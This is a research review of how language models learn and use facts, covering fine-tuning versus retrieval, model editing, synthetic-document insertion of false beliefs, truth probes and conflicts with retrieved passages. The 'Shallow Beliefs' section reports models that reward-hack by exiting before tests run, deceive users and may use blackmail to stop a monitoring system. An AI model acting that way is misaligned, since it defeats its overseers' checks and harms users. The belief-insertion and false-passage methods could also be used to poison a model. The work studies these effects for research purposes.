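Developers who want a model to know about recent events or company documents usually choose between further training and retrieval. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia text about US events in late 2023, after their models' training data ended, and gave the models the same text through retrieval or continued pretraining. In some runs they also trained on ten paraphrases of each passage. Yang and colleagues later made a similar comparison with events of 2024, using questions that require several pieces of information.

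| Model and events | No new text | Continued pretraining | Continued pretraining with paraphrases | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Orca 2 7B, 2023 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2023 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2024 | 27.8% | 32.9% | – | 67.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct, 2024 | 32.6% | 39.2% | – | 75.3% |

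Retrieval easily beat training for every model. Mistral answered almost half of the 2023 questions correctly without being given any text about the events, so the gains are more informative than the scores. Retrieval added 39 points to its score, training on the text added 2, and training with paraphrases added 11.

Training also made the models worse at using retrieved text. Mistral scored 87.5% with retrieval alone but 81.0% when Ovadia and colleagues first trained it on the same news. Llama 2 fell from 58.5% to 32.6%, below its score with no new text. A developer who combines training and retrieval therefore can't assume that the gains from each will add together.

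These comparisons favor retrieval because the collection always contained the passage each question was based on, and that passage was correct. The results would be different if the passage were wrong or missing.

Commercial models of the time also had trouble with fine-tuned facts. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach models facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight, age and job. The table shows the results for the OpenAI models.

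| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Yes-or-no question about one fact, before and after training | 38% → 45% | 63% → 54% | 57% → 61% |
| Comparison of two people, before and after training | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |

The models could recite the facts but hardly use them. One learned that a person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then answered "No" when asked if Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds. On a separate set of news questions, the researchers changed the year to one in the future, so the model should have declined to answer, but it declined at most 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 models barely learned even the exact training questions about the invented people, which suggests that the fine-tuning service can greatly affect the results.

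Wu and colleagues' results show that a high score on the training questions is a poor predictor of how well a model can use what it has learned. They didn't test the same facts in the prompt, so their results can't show how much better that would have worked.

Better training data can close most of the gap with retrieval. Abonizio and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B 468 free-response questions about their 117 news articles. Continued pretraining on the original articles helped only a little. Training on up to 40 rewritten versions of each article, ranging in style from simple to difficult and including questions and answers, brought the model close to the accuracy it reached with the best-matching article in its prompt.

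Some of that improvement may come from practice on similar questions, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rewritten articles. Without the question-and-answer versions, accuracy fell to about the level achieved by retrieving short extracts instead of whole articles. Retrieving extracts was noticeably less accurate than retrieving whole articles, even with the same collection and model. The size of retrieval's advantage therefore depends on how the system splits its documents as well as on how the trained model learned them. Llama 2's own paraphrases were about as useful as GPT-4o's, so this kind of training doesn't require a stronger model.

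After supervised fine-tuning, the two Llama 2 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored 83% and 88% on the 2024 events, above retrieval, but the training included practice at this kind of test. The researchers' other test, a set of science questions called QASC, suggests how much such practice can help. Training on 17 million sentences of science text barely changed the models' scores, which were 34–45% depending on the model and subject. After supervised training on other QASC questions, they scored 78–87%, compared with 60–76% for retrieval.

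The practice questions probably taught the models how to pick the right option, perhaps including patterns that reveal wrong ones. They seem unlikely to have taught the models more science than 17 million sentences did. Learning how to pick the right option could also explain much of supervised fine-tuning's lead on the 2024 events.

The evidence favours putting a new fact in the prompt over plain continued pretraining when a model needs to use the fact flexibly, at least if the text is correct and easy to find. But when the training data included enough varied wordings or added inferences, trained models did almost as well as prompted ones, and sometimes better, so the evidence doesn't show that facts in the weights are inherently less usable. Reliability also includes holding on to a fact, and Slocum and colleagues found that models often give up a prompted fact when challenged.

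### Examples that the model does or doesn't know

A prompt can also influence answers that come from memory. Developers often include a few worked examples, such as other questions with answers, to show the model what they want. These examples can affect how well the model recalls the answer to a new question, even though they don't contain that answer.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes how a model can learn to use such examples. In pretraining, the model relied on a sentence's grammar to tell which kind of fact to supply. Fine-tuning then taught it to infer this from the examples in the prompt. It could also do this for people or things absent from the fine-tuning data, so it had learned a new way to recall facts it already had about them.

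Fine-tuning on unknown facts can encourage a model to guess, and unknown examples in a prompt might do the same. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*. They first checked which examples a model could answer on its own, then built prompts from examples it got right (known), examples it got wrong (unknown), or a mixture. For questions with several answers, the mixture used examples where the model knew about half the answers.

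These results are for Llama 2 13B. The first three tests ask for lists of facts, and their scores combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it gave. The other scores are accuracy.

| Test | Unknown | Random | Mixed | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| QAMPARI (long lists) | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
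| QUEST (combined conditions) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 33.1 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 72.2 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| SNLI (the same, with other texts) | 62.7 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

The mixture performed best every time, including when the researchers gave the three factual tests to GPT-3.5. Unknown examples did better than known ones on QAMPARI and GSM8K, but much worse on RTE and SNLI.

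Lee and colleagues suggest in their summary that unknown examples may lower performance by encouraging hallucination. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeat in *Gradual Learning* that unfamiliar examples make prompts less effective. The evidence for this on factual questions is weak. The large drops were on RTE and SNLI, which test whether one text follows from another and require few outside facts. On the three factual tests, scores with known and unknown examples differed by about one point or less, and neither kind was consistently better.

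In a more careful test, showing known answers did tend to help. Lee and colleagues kept the example questions the same and changed only which correct answer they showed. For a question asking for a US president, they could show a famous president or an obscure one. The model tended to answer new questions more accurately when the examples showed answers it found more predictable. Putting the best-known answers first in each list also helped slightly, mostly because the model then gave more of the correct answers.

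Even so, unknown facts seem to harm factual recall far less in a prompt than in fine-tuning. After long training on unknown facts, the model in Gekhman et al. lost almost half of its best-known answers. Llama 2, given unknown facts in its prompt, scored at most about a point lower on the factual tests than it did with random examples. The amounts of data are hardly comparable, though, since a prompt held five or six examples and the fine-tuning set had thousands.

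## Facts inserted by model editing and by synthetic documents

Model editing and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can add a new fact to a model or replace one it already has. Researchers often use them to insert false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. A true fact may be firmly established in a model because many good sources repeat it, but an inserted false claim is supported only by the method used to insert it.

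### How an edit works

Editing starts with a search for the weights that store the fact. Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as one about the location of the Space Needle. In the first run, they use the model normally and record its internal activity at every layer and token. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore the recorded activity at one layer and one token. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that point in the network carries information about the fact. Many of these points are in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

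The editor then treats a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table that turns a subject's key k into a value Wk. This method isn't specific to the architecture behind ChatGPT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, on the grounds that any linear transformation can serve as such a table.

ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes the value for the key k* to a new one, v*. Written out in full, the update is

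Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C again summarises the layer's usual keys. The added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes as u·vᵀ. It can therefore push outputs in only one direction, from the old value towards the new one. The output for any other subject, with key k, moves along that direction by

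(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

of the full distance.

C reduces an edit's effect on subjects that share a common key component with the edited subject, but not on those that share a rare one. For example, suppose that keys have only two components, that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1 because the first component is much more common in ordinary text, and that the edited subject has the key (1, 1). A subject with the key (1, 0) then moves by 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the distance that the edited subject moves. Without C, it would move by 50%. But a subject with the key (0, 1) moves by 99%.

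ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and K₀ holds the keys of facts that should stay as they are. The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

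ROME forces the layer to output the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on the new facts if that disturbs the old ones less.

AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT, is designed to avoid this compromise. It multiplies the change by a projection P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for the protected keys don't change. Slocum and colleagues computed P for their AlphaEdit edits from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In the two-component example, if all the sampled keys lay along the first component, the subject at (1, 0) would not move, but the one at (0, 1) would move the full distance because P protects only keys like those in the sample.

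### What edits miss and what they disturb

Changing one fact can change others. If the Space Needle were in Paris, visitors would pay for tickets in euros, and Seattle would have one landmark fewer. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The ROME formula does not account for them because it attaches one new value to one key. Any consequence that the model stores under a different key keeps its old value unless the two keys overlap.

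Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This fits the one-way recall that Berglund and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues also warn that a successfully edited model will still produce plausible claims that have no basis in evidence. They present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for large-scale training, so it's a little unfair to judge it as a product. AlphaEdit has the more practical aim of making large batches of edits while preserving the model's quality.

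Side effects can build up over many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits moves an unrelated subject's output by 1% of the size of a full edit. If the directions are random, the total movement is typically √1000 × 1%, or about 32% of a full edit. If they are all the same, it is ten times a full edit. The interference that damages old facts in fine-tuning works in the same way. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists other risks: an edited model may apply a new fact too widely, answer inconsistently when updates conflict, or hallucinate more if nobody verifies the updates.

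### Why early success rates were too high

Model-editing papers used to report success rates that depended on teacher forcing, a lenient test. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in a single pass. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself.

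Suppose an edit is meant to move the Space Needle to Kuala Lumpur, but the edited model still answers "Seattle". The model has the first word wrong, but a test that uses teacher forcing then supplies "Kuala", and almost any model will continue with "Lumpur". If the test counts correct words, this failed edit scores 50%.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with normal generation while keeping the rest of the test the same. Every editing method scored lower with normal generation, and the weaker methods lost the most, so teacher forcing had made the gap between weak and strong methods look smaller than it was. Teacher forcing is a sensible way to stabilise training, but a deployed model isn't given the correct answer as it generates.

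More recent work has started to use the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses normal generation as a core measure, and reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse without it after aggressive changes to the weights. The problem affects even the most basic measure of reliability, which is whether the model can state the new fact when asked directly.

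### The same false claims by three routes

Slocum and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of inserted facts. They used three methods to insert 24 claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted the claims by how plausible they would seem to the model.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
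| Recent events, before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious group. Besides the wrong temperature, it has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla. (One of the claims about later events, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, matches what really happened, at least as the study's list describes it.)

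Each claim came with several paragraphs of background explaining why it was true and what followed from it. The background was meant to settle questions that the claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of a persuasive prompt for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the background into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject with an old and a new ending. For SDF, another model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. The 40,000 documents for each claim totalled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate.

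Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response as consistent with the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers excluded unclear responses. The table shows how strongly the false claims held.

| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Strong, less so for egregious claims | Weak | Strong, less so for egregious claims |
| Self-scrutiny and debate | Weak | Weak | Strong, except for some egregious claims |
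| Standard truth probe | Strong, except for the most egregious claims | Weak | Strong, except for the most egregious claims |
| Adversarial truth probe | Weak | Weak | Strong only for the most plausible claims |

Results for events after the end of the training data need careful interpretation because the original model already favoured many of the false versions before anyone inserted them. The researchers chose surprising real events, so a false version in which little happened could seem more likely than the truth.

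### Using a claim without mentioning it

Three of the tests contain no questions about the claim itself. They consist of practical tasks, such as the smart oven code; rough estimates, such as the bakery budgets; and questions about a direct consequence of the claim, such as temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.

Prompted and SDF models both used the false claims in these tests, sometimes in reasoning several steps removed from the original claim. In a model trained on the false law of gravity, that law affected an estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. SDF claims also affected answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

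AlphaEdit often inserted one part or consequence of a claim without the rest. This was partly because AlphaEdit works best with short subjects and short endings, like "The capital of France is" and "Rome", and the claims didn't fit that form. The Kansas claim, for example, involves a particular amendment, a vote and a margin. If the edited sentence mentioned only "the amendment", the model couldn't connect it with the other edits. If the sentence gave more context, AlphaEdit's key vector for the subject also included information from the rest of the sentence, and the new fact became attached to that whole phrase.

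The comparison between AlphaEdit and SDF is also uneven because SDF used much more text. The researchers partly checked whether this mattered by giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim, but it didn't consistently do better. More text alone would probably not have made AlphaEdit match SDF. Still, the results apply more to complicated stories than to the single facts for which Meng and others designed these editing methods.

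### Holding on under challenge

Prompted claims held up much less well when challenged. After a warning that its recent training had included something false, the SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

A likely explanation is that a prompted model can return to its original memory when it stops following the prompt, whereas SDF changes that memory. This makes the test harder for an SDF model if passing means returning to the truth.

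In another test, the model had to find the error in a text that stated the false claim. SDF models usually missed it unless the claim was very implausible. Given the false Kansas story, one model objected to a detail about the resulting abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. But the model trained on the inverse cube law could identify the law as false, even though it used that law to solve physics problems. Using only one type of question can therefore mislead researchers about how firmly a model holds a fact.

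The researchers also inserted six false claims into Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. None consistently weakened the claims. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on the false figure of 450°F. It changed its position partway through an answer at most about 10% of the time, tending to move towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones.

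The longest useful reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, after which the model repeated itself. That is short for a current reasoning model, and newer models may be better at detecting contradictions. However, across several model families from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the inserted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones.

### What the probes found

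A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics, such as whether a certain company was an airline. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each inserted claim. They counted a claim as fully inserted only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false.

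Prompted claims and claims taught through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) both passed this test in most cases. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a claim will hold up, since the model internally represented the prompted claims as true but often abandoned them when challenged.

The researchers therefore built a stricter, adversarial probe. They used SDF to insert 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not inserted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. Including true inserted facts kept the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic training.

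This probe identified most of the false claims, including most of those from SDF. It failed on all five claims about events after the end of the training data and on three of the five about recent events before it. For these claims, the researchers found no linear feature that distinguished the falsehoods from real knowledge. When they removed the inserted true facts, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic training, it identified more of the claims about recent events but still missed some.

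A model's internal representation of a claim can be distinctive without marking the claim as false. The researchers broke the adversarial probe down into simpler features. Some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting their style. This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a probe.

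### Variety and plausibility

The variety of the documents mattered as well as the total amount of text. The researchers kept the training set at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same background text. Greater variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much better at using the claim in related tasks. Similarly, varied biographies in pretraining made facts easier to recall from a name alone.

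A direct question can't distinguish a model trained on paraphrases of a fact from one trained on varied documents about it. Both could answer 450°F when asked what temperature to bake a cake at, but perhaps only the second would set a smart oven to that temperature.

Consistency with the background story and clear statements of the claim also helped, while realism mattered much less. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made almost no difference, so the models weren't giving noticeably more weight to sources that looked trustworthy.

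Instilling a false claim in a model usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Implausible claims needed more. One very implausible claim was that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. The model's answers supported this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. For the more plausible claims, the smaller set worked just as well.

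One measure of a claim's plausibility was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well SDF would later work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

Predicting how firmly a model holds an SDF fact therefore requires knowing how plausible the fact was beforehand, as well as how the model acquired it.

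### Training on documents that deny the claim

Labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from learning its contents. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims, even though the original model could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

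In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Although the documents included repeated warnings that the stories were false, the researchers report that the average rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% in Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters.

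The trained models also used the false story when answering other questions. They predicted that Sheeran would easily beat someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, according to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news article about the study. Naming the real winner in the documents reduced belief more than a warning did, but the average belief rate was still 39.9%.

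When the same documents were in the prompt, the models recognised the claims as false. Because the text was the same, this is unusually good evidence that how a model receives information matters in itself. The amount of exposure differed, since training involved many documents, but more documents also meant more warnings. A company that trains a model on a file of common myths and corrections could teach it the myths, while the same file might work well in a prompt.

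In one exception, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false claim and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true. They suggest that the training had affected how the model played a role rather than how it ordinarily answered. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document was less effective.

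### Belief, pretence and later training

A model could pass all these tests by role-playing belief in a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an online essay, argues that current tests can't distinguish this from actually believing the claim. Harmful claims might make a better test, because a model may refuse to role-play believing them, but the essay concludes that even this doesn't always work.

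Slocum and colleagues compared SDF models with an ordinary model told to pretend that the false claims were true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, it gave up the subtle claims and the recent events far more often than the SDF model did. Simple pretence therefore doesn't explain the SDF results. A more persistent kind of role-play could, and it is hard to think of a question that would rule that out.

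*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief. It also suggests that whether a belief changes with the context probably depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from. The plausibility results partly support this. But the same 24 claims held up very differently after SDF than in a prompt, so content can't be the whole explanation.

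An experiment on continued training gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Earlier work found that a training prompt that describes reward hacking as acceptable can prevent this spread. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by putting the idea that reward hacking is acceptable into the model's weights beforehand.

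Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including debate and hostile prompts. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time.

| Training | Misbehaviour score in individual runs |
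|---|---|
| Reward hacking only | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Synthetic documents, then reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents had made the problem worse. With nine runs, such a complete separation would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the difference was already there after the document training, on a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. But the models trained on documents still scored higher without that test. The prompt, by contrast, kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

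In a second experiment, SDF did change the effect of later training. About 19,000 documents described models that cheat as a philosophical type that prefers to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave more answers that judged actions this way, whereas learning to cheat without the documents had not had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, in this case the link between cheating and bad behaviour.

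The experiment covered one model and one training environment, and whether cheating is acceptable is more a matter of attitude than of fact, so the result may not apply to facts such as baking temperatures. But it shows that a model can pass demanding tests of belief in a claim while older associations continue to shape what it learns next.

### Firmly held and false

Surviving a challenge is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims survive more often than false ones. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can remove much of that difference. As an invented example, suppose a model holds equal numbers of true claims and SDF falsehoods, and that 95% of the true claims and 85% of the falsehoods survive a debate. A surviving claim then has a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53% chance of being true, up from 50% before the debate. If the falsehoods had come from a prompt and only 20% of them survived,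 the chance would be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

Arguing with a model is therefore a reasonable way to test claims from its prompt, but it works poorly for claims learned in training. The most plausible falsehoods are the most troublesome, because they take the least training to insert and hold up best under scrutiny, and even the adversarial probe can miss them.

Outside evidence had more effect than argument. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts, the models became much less likely to repeat the false ones. For most types of claim, a search that returned the false account moved an ordinary model about as far in the other direction. Whether true or false, the text was more persuasive as a search result than in a system prompt.

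## Retrieved passages that contradict the model's memory

Slocum and colleagues found that models tend to follow search results whether they are true or false, so retrieval can correct a wrong memory or override a right one. Researchers call a disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. They usually create one by giving a model a passage that contradicts what it answers on its own.

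### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. To create a conflict with the model's memory, they replaced every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage. The models often gave the original answer anyway. Jeripity Venkata (2026), who reviews this work in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that they ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time.

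Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so a text that moves the Space Needle to Paris may still mention Puget Sound, which hints that something is wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead used fluent passages written to support the false answer throughout, and models changed their answers about 96% of the time. But when the prompt also included a passage that agreed with the model's memory, models tended to follow that one.

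Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the coherence of the passages. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, two years apart, so we can't tell from this comparison whether coherence explains the gap.

Real documents produce a similar bias towards memory. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes earlier work in which models usually updated a wrong answer after reading a real document, but were more likely to keep the wrong answer if it appeared in the text, even in passing.

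### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how the size of an error affects whether a model repeats it. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with the excerpt that contained its answer.

Six models answered every question from memory, then with the correct excerpt, then with altered versions of it. The false numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the false years were off by up to a century. Names and places were changed slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

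The table covers the cases where either the memory or the excerpt was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Only memory right: kept it | Only memory right: repeated the excerpt | Only excerpt right: used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
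| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with a false one from the retrieved passage 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so about half as often but was just as likely to use a correct passage, so a model can become less susceptible to false passages without ignoring true ones.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a collection of documents must be before it is worth using. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with the correct excerpt. With a false excerpt, it would get only about 0.467 × 0.327 ≈ 15% right, because it abandons most of its correct memories. If a share s of the excerpts is right, its accuracy with retrieval is

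0.94s + 0.15(1 − s)

This exceeds 46.7% once s passes about 40%. The threshold is about 29% for Claude Opus, which had similar accuracy from memory but kept more of its correct answers when a passage contradicted them.

The models repeated a false value less often the more extreme it was. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted an excerpt that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the excerpt gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. (The correct figure was 30 mg, so resistance isn't always a sign of knowledge.)

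The model also adopted the excerpt's value less often when it was more confident in its answer from memory. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in that answer. For every 10-point rise in this probability, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At that rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by only 10 to 45 points.

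### Correcting with token probabilities

One method uses the link with confidence to choose between the passage and the model's memory. It generates one answer with the passage and one without, then keeps the answer with the higher average token probability.

The two sets of probabilities aren't on the same scale, though. The probabilities of answers given with a passage bunch together at one end, while those of answers from memory are spread almost evenly. A better version of the method therefore compares percentiles. Suppose a model gives 350°F for the cake from memory with a probability of 0.80, and 450°F after reading a false recipe with a probability of 0.90. The simple rule picks 450°F. But if 0.80 is higher than 75% of the probabilities for answers from memory, and 0.90 is higher than only 30% of those for answers with passages, the percentile rule picks 350°F.

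These are the results for GPT-4o. The accuracy column gives equal weight to cases where only the memory was right and cases where only the excerpt was right.

| Rule | Accuracy | False excerpt replaced a correct memory | Wrong memory replaced a correct excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the excerpt | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| Higher probability | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |

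The percentile rule prevents most of the damage from false passages, but it also makes the model ignore correct ones four times as often. On these figures, the rule improves overall accuracy only if the passage, rather than the model's memory, is wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts between them. A company with a well-kept document collection could therefore lose accuracy by using the rule. It also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

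### Which patterns hold in newer models

Newer models follow a lone false statement even more often than GPT-4o did. Jeripity Venkata added one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. The table shows how often five models repeated the falsehood in three settings: with the sentence alone, after the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn, and with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

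| Model | Alone: obscure subjects | Alone: popular subjects | After answering: obscure | After answering: popular | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
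| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Some of this deference was reasonable, because the models didn't know many of the answers. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right without help. But in a version of the test where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

When a model copies its source this faithfully, the better its memory is, the more accurate the source must be for retrieval to help. If GPT-5.5 follows correct sentences as readily as false ones, a collection would have to be correct on about 63% of these questions for the model to do as well as it does from memory alone.

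The effect of confidence also appears here, but it is weaker. Popularity, a rough stand-in for confidence, made almost no difference to the three commercial models when they saw the false sentence alone. Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted the false sentence more on popular subjects, but only after they had stated their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence directly, so a test using token probabilities might still find an effect with a single passage.

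Popularity may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote paper, reports that resistance is better predicted by whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute. Models were harder to persuade about such facts, which is unfortunate because those are the facts for which people most need retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. However, that study's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry may not involve the fact being asked about.

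The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document, but the commercial models almost always ignored it when told to use their own knowledge.

Telling a model to answer from its own knowledge works less well when a contradicting passage is more convincing. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction along with passages that agreed with its original answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might give Mars's gravity as the cause, and an absurd one might give a dance party. GPT-5.2 kept its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one.

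The effect of plausibility therefore persists, but the drop to 33.7% isn't an exact measure of error. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have switched to another acceptable answer.

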